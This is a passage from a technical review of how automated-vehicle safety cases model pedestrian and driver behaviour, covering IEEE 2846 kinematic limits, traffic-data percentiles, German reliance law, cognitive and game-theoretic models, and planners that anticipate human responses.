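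That check compares the output of the safety-related model with performance objectives. It can show that a value makes the car brake too late or stop too often. Developers have to observe pedestrians to find out whether they stay below the assumed speed. A developer who adjusts the value until the car drives well still needs evidence that pedestrians behave as assumed.

An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds scenarios and road users. IEEE's *Overview of 2023 Projects* (2023) lists merging lanes and lane changes among the additions, along with guidelines for building complex scenarios from simple ones. At that time, the group writing the amendment expected to finish in early 2024. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the approved draft is on sale and the formal version is due in summer 2026. The group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and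 Nvidia, while regulators occasionally attend as observers. Developers of automated cars have therefore had a large part in deciding the minimum they must consider, though they also have much of the relevant data.

### Three hours of traffic in Aachen

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) supplies values for four of the scenarios. The values come from drone recordings made on the campus of RWTH Aachen University in Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. In almost three hours on weekdays, the drone captured 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Filming from above avoids the blind spots of sensors on a car.

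Their script treated each car in turn as the automated one, looked for the four scenarios around it, and stored the movements of everyone involved. The limit for each quantity was the largest stored value. The table gives the main results.

| Scenario and quantity | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Motorcyclists | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beside the car** (cases) | 4,416 | 73 | 92 | 2,832 |
| Sideways speed, m/s | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
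| Sideways acceleration, m/s² | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| Sideways wander, m | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| **In front of the car** (cases) | 3 | 132 | 17 | 328 |
| Hardest braking, m/s² | 0.95 | 2.46 | 1.94 | 2.01 |
| **Behind the car** (cases) | 2 | 130 | 20 | 352 |
| Hardest acceleration, m/s² | 0.90 | 1.79 | 2.15 | 2.66 |
| **Crossing away from a crosswalk** (cases) | 1,464 | 173 | – | – |
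| Forward speed, m/s | 8.24 | 13.13 | – | – |
| Forward acceleration, m/s² | 6.45 | 2.36 | – | – |
| Hardest braking, m/s² | 2.96 | 4.54 | – | – |

The study shows that the standard's method works on real recordings, and as far as Certad and colleagues know, nobody had tried it before. Several of the values would be dangerous to use in a car. No vehicle in front braked harder than about 2 m/s², presumably because nobody had to make an emergency stop during those three hours. With that limit for the vehicle in front and a following vehicle able to brake at 4 m/s², the RSS formula gives a minimum gap of zero. The zero sideways speed for cyclists would leave no allowance for a wobble and is hard to reconcile with the 66 centimetres by which their position varied.

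The limits on weakest braking are even worse. For a vehicle behind the car, the limit is 0.0001 m/s², because at some moment a driver was barely slowing. Assuming that a following driver will brake at least that hard is almost the same as assuming no braking. The safety case needs the weakest braking by drivers who had to stop, and an ordinary recording contains few such cases. The data also provided no response times, which Certad and colleagues left to the existing literature.

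A maximum depends heavily on how long the drone was in the air. If encounters are independent and all come from the same kind of traffic, the chance that the next one exceeds the largest of *N* earlier ones is 1/(*N* + 1). For the 1,464 crossing pedestrians that is 1 in 1,465, so a fleet meeting 10,000 such crossings a day would see pedestrians exceed the maximum speed about seven times a day. For the three pedestrians walking ahead of a car, the chance is one in four, and Certad and colleagues warn that the maximum from these three may not be representative. Tracking errors can also inflate a maximum, and an acceleration of 6.45 m/s² on foot looks suspiciously high.

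Values from elsewhere are no more consistent. The working group reviewed 30 documents for IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022). Its slides include an average speed of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk without signals, maxima of 1.8 m/s for walking and 4.0 m/s for jogging in a laboratory, and a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing a junction illegally. One entry gives 12.4 m/s for running, roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record.

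With the reaction time and braking of the kerb example, a car needs 2.8 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. In that time a pedestrian covers about 4 metres at 1.5 m/s, 13 metres at 4.6 m/s and 35 metres at 12.4 m/s. If the designer assumes 12.4 m/s, the car has to slow even for people well inside a shop. The lower figures come from different tasks and settings as well as different places, so their spread does not show a difference between countries.

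### What a percentile means for a fleet

Instead of setting the limit at the maximum, a developer can choose how often to let people exceed it. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) do this in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* for the United Nations lane-keeping regulation, which requires that an activated system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" but puts no number on either term. "Preventable" depends on a model of a skilled, attentive driver. They call a scenario reasonably foreseeable if its expected frequency is above a threshold ε per hour of driving. If a type of event occurs *n* times an hour and a share *p* of those events lies outside the limits, the limits must satisfy *np* = ε.

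The data cover 63 hours of driving in an instrumented car by 20 experienced drivers, who each drove a 50-kilometre route six times. The car ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. For a threshold of once in ten hours, *p* is therefore 0.1/20.6, about 0.5%, which puts the limit at the 99.5th percentile. For a threshold of once in a hundred hours, the limit is at the 99.95th percentile.

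The researchers tried two statistical methods to find the braking rate at these percentiles. One smooths all the observations into a continuous distribution. The other, from extreme-value theory, fits a curve to only the hardest tenth of the braking events.

| Threshold | Limit from the smoothed distribution | Limit from the extreme-value curve |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
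| Once in 100 hours | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

These rates are averages over a braking event, so the peaks were higher. With the same data and the same threshold, the choice of method still changes the stricter limit by 2 m/s². In the smoothed version, the developer also has to set limits on speed and on how much the car ahead slows. Many combinations of limits satisfy the equation, and widening one allows another to be narrower. De Gelder and Op den Camp find in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* that the choice of parameters for describing a scenario also has a significant influence.

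In *Defining Reasonably Foreseeable Parameter Ranges Using Real-World Traffic Data*, Nakamura, Muslim and colleagues (2022) derived parameter ranges from 960 cut-ins and 6,442 decelerations on Japanese highways. De Gelder and Op den Camp say that this method assumes a particular shape for each distribution and treats the parameters as independent, and that it would have produced different limits if applied to their own data. They add that nobody can say objectively which set of limits is better.

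A percentile that sounds strict may still be lenient on the developer, because a fleet meets so many events. If the car ahead slows 20.6 times an hour, as in the study, a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day would meet 206,000 such events a day.

| Limit on the leader's braking | Driving time per breach | Breaches per day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 5 hours | 2,060 |
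| 99.9th percentile | 49 hours | 206 |
| 99.99th percentile | 485 hours | 21 |
| 99.9999th percentile | 48,500 hours | 0.2 |

Most breaches will end harmlessly, but if one in 10,000 led to a collision, the fleet with a 99.9th-percentile limit would have a collision about every seven weeks from this one type of event.

Road users also breach a limit more often in some places and conditions than in others. A limit set at the 99.9th percentile for a whole city may be only at the 99th outside a school at four o'clock, and data from dry days are little guide to behaviour in rain. De Gelder and Op den Camp used data from drivers on one route in daylight and good weather, and they accept that a developer would need further arguments to use the results in a substantially different domain.

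Data are scarcest at the percentiles a fleet needs. As a rule of thumb, de Gelder and Op den Camp say that roughly 1/ε hours of data are needed. For a limit broken once a year across the fleet above, that is 3.65 million hours, as much as the fleet drives in a year. They had 63 hours, so they stopped at once in a hundred, and they warned that even this bound lay beyond their most extreme observations when they used the smoothed distribution.

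The extreme-value curve can in principle be extended to rarer events, and at once in 10,000 hours it gives a limit of about 5.8 m/s². But the curve is fitted to only about 130 braking events, so the parameter that sets the shape of its tail is very uncertain. Raising or lowering that parameter by one standard error (about 0.09, by the usual large-sample formula), with the other parameter fixed, moves the limit to about 4 or about 9 m/s², so a designer could defend almost any value in that range.

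Larger collections of recordings will help where data is thin. TNO (2024), the Dutch research organisation where de Gelder and Op den Camp work, describes StreetWise, a database that gathers scenarios from real roads and generates tests from them. Engineers can also use judgement. De Gelder and Op den Camp cite work at Waymo in which engineers combined basic scenarios with complicating factors and treated some of the results as foreseeable even though they might not appear in any recording.

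### What the law lets a driver expect

German road law uses a different test, the principle of reliance (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*), under which drivers who behave properly may rely on others to do the same. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes it as a fundamental idea that rests on traffic rules. Without it, a driver with a green light would have to slow at every junction in case somebody ran a red light.

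The principle has exceptions. Austria's road traffic act, which states the principle explicitly, does not apply it to children, people with impaired sight who carry a white stick, people who are evidently frail, or anyone whose visible behaviour shows that they cannot recognise the danger or act on it. The German road traffic regulations require drivers to rule out any danger to children, older people and people in need of help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. Swiss law requires special care when there are signs that a road user will not behave correctly.

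The legal and statistical tests can therefore disagree about the same act:

- Emergency braking for a child is lawful, however hard, but a limit at the 99.9th percentile may exclude it as too rare.
- A pedestrian who crosses against a red signal has broken the law, and an approaching driver may normally rely on people to wait. If one pedestrian in twenty does it at a particular crossing, it is foreseeable on any statistical reading.
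- A six-year-old standing quietly at the kerb may be statistically unlikely to run out. A German driver must still slow down.

German courts narrow the gap somewhat by not letting drivers assume that others will avoid violations so common that experience teaches people to expect them. In line with the statistics on red-light violations, the IEEE standard includes scenarios in which pedestrians cross against the signal and vehicles violate the right of way. Its literature review states that relying on others to obey traffic rules is not enough.

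The statistical reading is the better starting point for a safety case, which concerns harm rather than blame. Unlike a single percentile, though, the legal exceptions make the assumption depend on who is at the kerb and what that person is visibly doing. The IEEE classes group toddlers and marathon runners together as pedestrians. A developer could set separate limits for children, but the safety case would then also have to show that the car can reliably recognise a child.

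Geisslinger and colleagues build the reliance principle into a motion planner. The planner computes the area that each road user could legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside that area, the planner treats the road user as partly responsible and, when comparing paths, gives less weight, but never zero, to the risk they face. The aim is partly to be fair and partly to discourage people who know that automated cars will stop from running in front of them.

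A child who dashes into the road is also outside the legal area, and a planner that discounted the risk to that child for this reason would take less care where German law requires the most. The planner's injury estimate leaves out age on the ground that software should not value people differently. That is a reasonable rule for weighing harm, but a car can follow it and still use age to predict who might step into the road.

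### Recordings of people among human drivers

The Aachen pedestrians and the drivers around TNO's car were responding to human drivers, so these measurements could be unrepresentative if an automated vehicle's driving policy changes how people behave around it. TNO's car met 4.7 cut-ins an hour, but that rate depends partly on the gap the driver leaves. An automated car that keeps the full RSS distance leaves more room and could meet many more cut-ins.

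The same difficulty affects drivers behind an automated car. Their response time depends on whether they expect the car in front to brake, and an automated car may brake for things a human would ignore, such as a plastic bag. Pedestrians may wait longer to cross because they cannot see a driver looking at them. More footage of ordinary traffic would not reveal either effect.

A person's top running speed and a lorry's braking capacity do not depend on who is driving the approaching car, so existing measurements can support limits on what other road users can do around driverless cars. But only observing driverless cars on the road can show how often people use those abilities in front of them.

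## Theories of how people decide when they meet in traffic

A theory of behaviour can help researchers apply measurements made among human drivers to driverless cars, provided it links people's decisions to things the new vehicle changes, such as how it brakes and whether people expect it to stop. The theories below differ in how much of an encounter they explain and how thoroughly researchers have tested them.

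### Movements that also signal

In Markkula and colleagues' framework, a space-sharing conflict ends for a road user once they no longer think that both parties are heading for the same space at the same time. This can happen because someone changed course or because the road user learned something new, such as that the other driver has a red light.

People who meet in traffic have two tasks, moving and perceiving. For each task, they can act themselves, signal to others how they are acting, or ask others to act. That gives six types of behaviour, and a seventh is expressing thanks or annoyance. A driver who edges forward at a junction to see past a van is moving and perceiving, and also showing others that she wants to pull out. An ambulance driver uses the siren to ask people to notice the vehicle and get out of its way.

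Under this definition, a movement signals whatever others can reasonably infer from it, intended or not. An automated car that slows for a plastic bag near a crossing therefore signals that it is yielding. Following traffic rules strictly can also mislead people. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes legal norms from the informal social norms that drivers also follow. It gives the example of a car that always waits three seconds at a stop sign, leaving other drivers wondering why it doesn't move.

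The framework makes no numerical predictions, so engineers can't use it to estimate risk. They can use it to look for hazards, by asking how a pedestrian or driver might interpret each planned manoeuvre. Markkula and colleagues cite crash research that identified one kind of misinterpretation, a driver's mistaken belief that another would yield, as a key factor in fatal crashes at junctions.

### Evidence accumulation

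Evidence accumulation models describe a decision as a running total. A person takes in noisy information, adds it up, and acts when the total reaches a boundary. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, applied the idea to drivers turning left across oncoming traffic. In their model the total *x* changes according to

d*x* = *α*(*T* + *βD* − *θ*) d*t* + d*W*,

and the driver decides to go when *x* reaches +*b*, or to wait when it reaches −*b*, where

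*b* = *b*₀ / (1 + exp[−*k*(*T* − *τ*)]).

- *T* is the time until the oncoming car arrives, and *D* is its distance.
- *α* sets how strongly the driver responds to what they see, and *β* how much distance counts relative to time.
- *θ* is the critical value of *T* + *βD*. Above it the evidence favours going, and below it waiting.
- d*W* is random noise.
- *b*₀, *k* and *τ* set the height of the boundary and how it falls as the car gets closer.

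The falling boundary represents urgency, since a driver with little time left has to decide with less evidence. The model also adds a random delay for the time it takes to see the car and move the foot.

Suppose the oncoming car appears 120 metres and 6 seconds away, travelling at 20 m/s. These parameter values are illustrative, not taken from the study: *α* = 2, *β* = 0.02, *θ* = 7, *b*₀ = 2, *k* = 1 and *τ* = 5.5. At first *T* + *βD* is 8.4, so evidence for going builds up at 2.8 units a second, and the driver needs 1.24 units to commit. Half a second later the car is 110 metres and 5.5 seconds away. Evidence now builds up half as fast, but the driver needs only 1.0 unit to commit. Without noise, the driver has collected 1.05 units by then and has just decided to go. Seeing and moving add 0.3 seconds, so the driver presses the pedal about 0.8 seconds after the car appears.

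If the same car appears only 80 metres and 4 seconds away, the evidence favours waiting as strongly as it favoured going before, and the boundary drops to 0.36. Without noise, the driver would decide to wait after about a tenth of a second. But the noise over that time is typically about 0.3 units in either direction, almost enough to reach a boundary by itself. With these values the driver turns in front of the car about one time in eight, so the model produces dangerous turns without assuming that anyone is reckless.

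Zgonnikov and colleagues tested the model on 16 people in a driving simulator, who went first in 47% of 1,878 left turns with gaps of 4 to 6 seconds and 90 to 150 metres. The drivers went more often when the gap was larger in time or distance, and took longer to decide to go when the time gap was larger. A model with a fixed boundary predicts faster decisions in that case, because stronger evidence reaches the boundary sooner. Two simpler models with fixed boundaries matched the drivers' choices equally well but did not reproduce this pattern in the drivers' decision times.

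The full model reproduced the spread of response times in eight of the nine combinations of time and distance. In the ninth, with the smallest gap, the drivers went only 11 times, too few to compare. When Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted the model to only eight combinations, it still predicted the remaining one fairly well. Its predicted response times were furthest off for a car 150 metres and 4 seconds away, approaching at 135 km/h.

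The earlier study could not time decisions to wait, because a waiting driver does nothing that a simulator can record. Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024), in *Are you sure?*, therefore had 17 drivers press one button for "go" and another for "wait". Greater distance also lengthened response times, which contradicts the earlier result. When the gap was large, drivers were more confident in decisions to go and less confident in decisions to wait.

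To model overtaking, *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking* (2023) adds the driver's own speed, which can shift the starting total of evidence towards overtaking before the driver has assessed the gap.

*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation models to traffic. Seven compare accumulation with the simpler idea that people respond as soon as some cue passes a threshold. Five of these favour accumulation, one finds that it is a partial improvement, and one favours the threshold. Support for the falling boundary is mixed. Later studies of left turns and overtaking found that a fixed boundary did about as well. Two studies that estimated the boundary separately for each gap found that people needed the least evidence at intermediate gaps, a pattern that the falling boundaries in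 these models cannot produce.

The evidence is also less independent than the number of publications suggests. Of the 28 publications, 23 were co-written by at least one of the reviewers, and only ten test a model on data or conditions that its authors had not used to fit it. Half fit a single set of parameter values to everyone together, which may not describe any actual person. This is a problem for a safety case because the hastiest drivers matter most.

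The models give good reason not to assume one fixed response time in a safety case. When a car ahead brakes gently, its image grows slowly in the eyes of the driver behind, and under this theory that driver takes longer to respond than if the car had braked hard. If so, the response time in the RSS distance formula should depend on how the conflict develops. One of the reviewed studies also found that an external display on a yielding car acted like a fixed addition to a pedestrian's evidence for crossing, which suggests a way to estimate the effect of such a display.

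### Yielding as a game of chicken

Game theory treats the approaching car as another player whose choice depends on what the pedestrian does, whereas the accumulation models above treat it as a moving object. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side would rather go first but both lose badly if neither gives way.

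Suppose that a pedestrian loses 1 unit by waiting, 1,000 in a crash and nothing by crossing freely. If the car fails to yield with probability *p*, the expected loss from stepping out is 1,000*p*, so the pedestrian crosses when *p* is below 0.001 and waits when it is above. If everyone knows that a car always stops, *p* is zero and the pedestrian always crosses. For someone in a hurry, who loses 5 units by waiting, the threshold rises to 0.005.

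The driver faces a similar choice. If the driver loses 1 by yielding and 100 in a crash, driving on is better as long as fewer than one pedestrian in a hundred steps out. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. Either pedestrians wait and drivers keep going, or drivers yield and pedestrians walk. The first outcome is impossible if the car's software must always yield.

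Millard-Ball infers that pedestrians will be able to step out in front of automated cars with impunity. UC Santa Cruz's announcement of his work says he concludes from this that the cars may be slow in cities and so less attractive to buy, and that neighbourhoods may shift towards pedestrians. The Register (2016) adds that people who do not already know that these cars defer to them will find out by encountering them. That would be a policy-induced shift, and the game at least predicts its direction.

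The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that the prediction depends on whether people can tell which cars are automated. Suppose they cannot, and that human drivers fail to yield 2% of the time while automated cars always yield. With the values above, stepping out is the better choice only once more than 95% of cars are automated. If automated cars carry a visible mark, stepping out is the better choice in front of even the first one.

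The game's most serious omission for safety is stopping distance. Even a car that always tries to yield will fail to if someone steps out too close to it, so *p* jumps from about zero to about one as the car approaches. A pedestrian who has learned that automated cars always stop may step out when the car is too close to do so. The simple game also has each side choose once, but in real traffic they watch each other for several seconds and adjust. It assumes that the pedestrian has seen the car. It also ignores local custom. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* observes that residents of Rome cross calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate and then dash.

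*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* argues that models need to go beyond game theory and treat communication between drivers explicitly. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, present such a model for two drivers merging on a motorway. Each driver responds to the risk they perceive and communicates with the other, and the model does not assume that either is rational. It reproduces both who goes first and how the drivers control their cars.

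A safety case can use the game to argue that, over time, more people will step out in front of a car that always yields. Estimating how many more requires experiments with real people.

### Concern for others, and how far people think ahead

The pedestrian and driver in the game care only about their own costs, yet drivers often wave people across. Social value orientation measures how much weight someone gives to another person's outcome. A common way to write it is

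*U* = *u*(own) · cos *φ* + *u*(other) · sin *φ*,

where *φ* is an angle. At 0° a person is purely selfish, at 45° they count both outcomes equally, and at 90° they care only about the other. A competitive person, who likes to see the other lose, has a negative angle. Suppose that yielding costs a driver 3 seconds and saves a pedestrian 8. The driver yields if tan *φ* is above 3/8, or in other words if *φ* is above about 21°.

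Wang and colleagues report that researchers have used cognitive models to measure such preferences in people interacting with an automated vehicle. The difficulty for a safety case is that the car sees the driver's movements but not the preferences behind them. A driver who speeds up towards a crossing may be selfish, or may want to get past quickly so that the pedestrian waits less. A car that relies on a driver's apparent kindness could be wrong within a second or two, so a safety claim should also hold for selfish drivers.

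People also differ in how far they follow a chain of reasoning about each other. In models of limited-depth reasoning, a level-0 person does something simple, such as carrying on regardless. A level-1 person picks the best response to a level-0 person, a level-2 person the best response to level 1, and so on. Stopping the chain at some level avoids the circular reasoning that Chater and colleagues worried about, but it can lead to a collision. Suppose that a pedestrian and a driver both reason at level 2:

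1. The pedestrian imagines a driver who expects pedestrians to walk regardless. That driver would yield, so the pedestrian walks.
2. The driver imagines a pedestrian who expects cars to drive on regardless. That pedestrian would wait, so the driver keeps going.

Each person has reasoned correctly from a wrong assumption about the other. Crash researchers have found mistaken expectations of this kind behind fatal collisions at junctions. The theory shows how they can arise between two attentive people, but to predict how often this happens, a modeller has to know how many people reason at each level and what they assume a level-0 person would do.

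### One model for a whole encounter

Each of these theories covers part of an encounter. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) combined several of them in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, which models a driver and a pedestrian. They removed and added components to find out which were necessary to produce five behaviours that earlier studies had observed in traffic.

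In the full model, each person repeatedly considers small changes to their speed and estimates the value of each:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*b* | *a*) · *V*(*a* | *b*).

Here *a* is the person's own action, *b* is what the other might do (in effect, pass first or second), and the sum runs over the possibilities for *b*. The probability *P*(*b* | *a*) depends on how the other has been moving and on how attractive *b* would be to them if the person did *a*. This simple theory of mind accounts for how the person's own movement affects the other. The person sees the other's position with some error and accumulates the estimated values over time. They change speed only when one action has become clearly better than continuing as before.

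| Behaviour | What the model needed to produce it |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian slows before crossing in front of a yielding car | Values estimated half a second ahead |
| A pedestrian starts to cross before a yielding car has stopped | Values estimated half a second ahead |
| A driver brakes harder than necessary and stops well short of the crossing | Values estimated over the longer term, plus a prediction of how the pedestrian will respond |
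| A driver who is not yielding speeds up | The same, though the model's drivers sped up less than real ones |
| A pedestrian hesitates before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding | Errors in perception (some simpler versions managed it through uncertainty about the driver's intentions, but they failed on the two driver behaviours) |

In the model, a driver who has decided to yield stops early because braking harder encourages the pedestrian to cross sooner, so the car need not wait. A model that predicts only half a second ahead does not capture this benefit. The modeled pedestrian hesitates because they may misjudge the car's arrival by a second either way. They gain little if the car comes a second late, but it may hit them if it comes a second early. Averaged over both possibilities, crossing looks worse than it would if they knew the exact arrival time.

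Markkula and colleagues then compared the model with two experiments. In the first, 60 people in a virtual-reality laboratory made 7,200 decisions about crossing between cars. When a car yielded, they tended to cross either early or at about the time it had almost stopped, with fewer crossings in between. The model reproduced this pattern only in versions with both evidence accumulation and Bayesian perception, which combines each noisy observation with what the person already expects. In the second experiment, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian in linked simulators, 1,280 times in all. The model predicted well how the outcome depended on timing and on whether there was a zebra crossing. The researchers had not fitted the model to either set of data, though they used the first to choose between versions.

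Given these results, a safety case should not assume that pedestrians at the kerb wait until a yielding car has stopped, or that someone who has let the first opportunity pass has decided to wait. The second peak comes just as the car is stopping, shortly before software set to wait only briefly might release the brake.

With some parameter values, the model's driver or pedestrian stays still for ever, and the model covers only one driver and one pedestrian in a simple layout. Markkula and colleagues accept that other mechanisms, perhaps rules of thumb with no prediction, might explain the same behaviour, though they expect any such explanation to be complex too. They suggest social value orientation as a possible addition to the model, since a wish to spare the pedestrian a wait could explain why real drivers speed up more than the model's driver does.

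### Active inference and other recent work

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, aims to explain perception and action with one principle. In this theory, a person chooses the plan with the lowest expected "free energy". Roughly, this is a plan that is likely to lead to what the person prefers to observe (pragmatic value) and will reduce their uncertainty (epistemic value). A driver who edges forward to see past a van gains mainly epistemic value. The game of chicken doesn't explain this behaviour, because its players have nothing to find out by moving. The weakness of active inference is its flexibility. A modeller can account for almost any behaviour by choosing suitable preferences, so testing a model on new data matters more than achieving a good fit.

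A 2026 model of collision avoidance by Schumann and colleagues uses pragmatic value in this way. The simulated driver accumulates surprise as the current plan stops working, and changes plan when the surprise is large enough. According to Bontje and colleagues, removing the accumulation made the simulated drivers respond much faster than real ones. The full model largely matched data from road junctions, a new setting, without retuning, although Schumann and colleagues had set the original values by hand.

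Other recent studies in the review test the parts of accumulation models more directly. Ma and colleagues recorded brain activity while people decided whether to cross a road. In 2025 they found that a model in which people accumulate the expected benefit of crossing fitted the recordings better than one in which they accumulate the time until the car arrives. In 2026 they added a mental task and found that distracted people respond more weakly to the same evidence. Accumulation models did less well in other studies. Tian and colleagues (2025) applied an existing one, without refitting, to pedestrians crossing in front of yielding cars, and it matched the data in fewer conditions than a simple threshold model did. Huang and colleagues (2025) could reproduce when drivers steer to avoid a car that brakes ahead of them, but not when they steer to avoid one that cuts in.

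### Typical behaviour and dangerous behaviour

The evidence for all these theories is strongest for ordinary encounters, but a safety case mostly concerns the rare ones that end badly. Markkula (2021) acknowledged in a TU Delft webinar that any set of traffic recordings contains very little behaviour from crashes and near-crashes. He recommended cognitive models partly for this reason, since they may show how the mechanisms behind routine behaviour carry over to unrecorded situations.

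Data from real traffic give some support to the theory that drivers accumulate evidence before they brake. Bontje and colleagues report that in rear-end crashes and near-crashes, drivers' response times depended on how quickly the car ahead grew in their view, as the theory predicts, and not on a fixed delay. This support is indirect, because they did not fit an accumulation model to the events. Svärd and colleagues fitted one to crashes and near-crashes in 2021. The model matched the data better when its simulated drivers kept gathering evidence, at a reduced rate, while looking away from the road. But an earlier version, tuned by hand, braked later than real drivers in near-crashes, and the first model of this kind braked too early behind stationary vehicles.

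None of this yields a rate of dangerous behaviour. If an event never occurs in 1,878 left turns, its true frequency could still be about one in 600, even if the turns were independent and the drivers typical. In fact, 16 people aged 22 to 34 made all the turns, so the turns were not independent and the drivers were not typical. They also drove in a simulator, where a crash could not hurt them. A fitted model can give a probability of one in a million for some reckless turn, but that figure depends on the assumed shape of the noise, which the experiment did not test for such rare events.

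Many dangerous acts also have causes that the models leave out, such as alcohol, phone use or a ball rolling into the road. The work on drivers looking away suggests a way to include at least some of these causes. Researchers can measure how often and for how long people look away, then use a model to calculate how late they would respond. A safety case could then include estimates for events too rare to record, provided that the model correctly represents the effect of looking away.

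## Machines that predict and reason about other people

Cognitive theories describe how people in general decide whether to cross or wait, but an automated car has to forecast what a particular pedestrian will do in the next few seconds and update that forecast many times a second. A good forecast lets the car drive less cautiously than if it had to assume the worst case. It also adds an assumption about human behaviour to the safety case, because a manoeuvre that relies on a forecast may be unsafe if the forecast is wrong.

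### The freezing robot problem

In 2010, the roboticists Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person might go, rules out every path that somebody might block, and has none left. It then stops or makes a wide, sometimes dangerous detour, even though people walk through the same crowd without difficulty.

A vehicle may find no safe path because its predictions of people's movements are too uncertain. Suppose its software knows a pedestrian's velocity in each direction to within a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, and assumes that the velocity will stay the same. After five seconds, the standard deviation of the pedestrian's position is 1.5 metres, so a band that contains them 95% of the time is about 6 metres wide. One person can then block a whole corridor. Many researchers tried to solve this problem by predicting each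 person's movement more precisely.

Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better predictions of each person's path are not enough for a robot to move through a crowd. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, even a planner that has their exact paths will steer around the whole group, because it does not account for them making room. During one run in a university cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while moving out of people's way, while the people around it passed between one another by each moving aside a little.

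Trautman's alternative is to predict everyone's paths together, with the robot as one member of the crowd. The software samples possible paths for each person and the robot. It gives little weight to any combination in which two members of the crowd come too close, and the robot follows its own path from a likely combination.

He tested this over 488 runs in the Caltech dining hall at busy times. With nearly one person per square metre, the fullest version of the method did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A widely used reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, so the results do not show how well a robot would do with only its own sensors. A small wheeled robot also does much less harm than a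 car if someone fails to make room for it.

Later work supports the diagnosis. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the point that a robot with perfect individual predictions still freezes if it has no model of cooperation. *Frozone* (2020) steers a robot away from places where it is likely to freeze. In tests, the robot froze less often than with earlier methods, but Frozone's developers accept that they cannot prevent freezing altogether without human cooperation. A machine that must get through a dense crowd therefore depends on people making room for it.

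### Planning through another driver's response

Cars face a similar difficulty when they merge into busy traffic. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) says the usual approach is to treat other cars as moving obstacles, which is physically safe but makes the car defensive and hard for others to interpret. The car may never merge, or may get stuck at a four-way stop.

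Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had the car take account of its own effect on the other driver. Write *x* for the present situation, *r* for the car's next few actions and *h* for the driver's. The planner solves one optimisation inside another:

- *ĥ*(*r*) is the *h* that maximises the driver's reward *D*(*x*, *r*, *h*);
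- the car then chooses the *r* that maximises its own reward *C*(*x*, *r*, *ĥ*(*r*)).

The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for those that best explain a person's recorded driving. The car carries out the first step of its plan, observes what happens and plans again.

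For example, suppose merging ahead of a driver scores 10 for the car if the driver brakes and −1,000 if they do not, while merging behind scores 6. An obstacle planner assumes that the driver will keep going, so it merges behind. The nested planner predicts that the driver will brake to avoid a crash, so it merges ahead.

The optimisation produced several tactics that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and reversed slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. In a driving-simulator experiment, people's responses suggested that the car could influence them as it had planned. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) reports that the car earned a significantly higher reward than when it treated the person as an obstacle. That reward measures how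 well the car achieved its own goals, so the result is only weak evidence about safety.

In the 2018 work, the car also probes drivers, for instance by inching forward at a junction, to learn how attentive they are or how they drive. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, says the industry usually overlooks such influence on drivers. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) proposes using it to rearrange traffic between lanes, and acknowledges that the optimisation can implicitly "manipulate" human drivers.

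Planning this way takes more computation. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), nested planning took about four times as long as planning with the simplest predictor, so the car switches between models as it drives. In the road-capacity scheme, each car accounts for its influence on only one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. If that driver brakes, the planner does not predict how the next driver back will respond.

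### Relying on being yielded to

The nested planner assumes that the driver will choose the best response to the car's plan. A real driver may not have seen the car, or may think that they have priority. In the example above, merging ahead is no longer the better choice if the chance that the driver fails to brake is more than about 1 in 250. The planner leaves that possibility out of its calculation because it predicts a single response and treats it as certain.

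Suppose an automated car merges at 20 m/s, 12 metres ahead of a driver doing 25 m/s. If the driver starts braking at 2 m/s² after one second, the cars reach the same speed with less than a metre between them. If the driver looks away and responds after two seconds, they need to brake at more than 6 m/s² to avoid a collision. If they never respond, they hit the car after 2.4 seconds. Under RSS, with the values used earlier for the following distance, the minimum gap would be about 76 metres.

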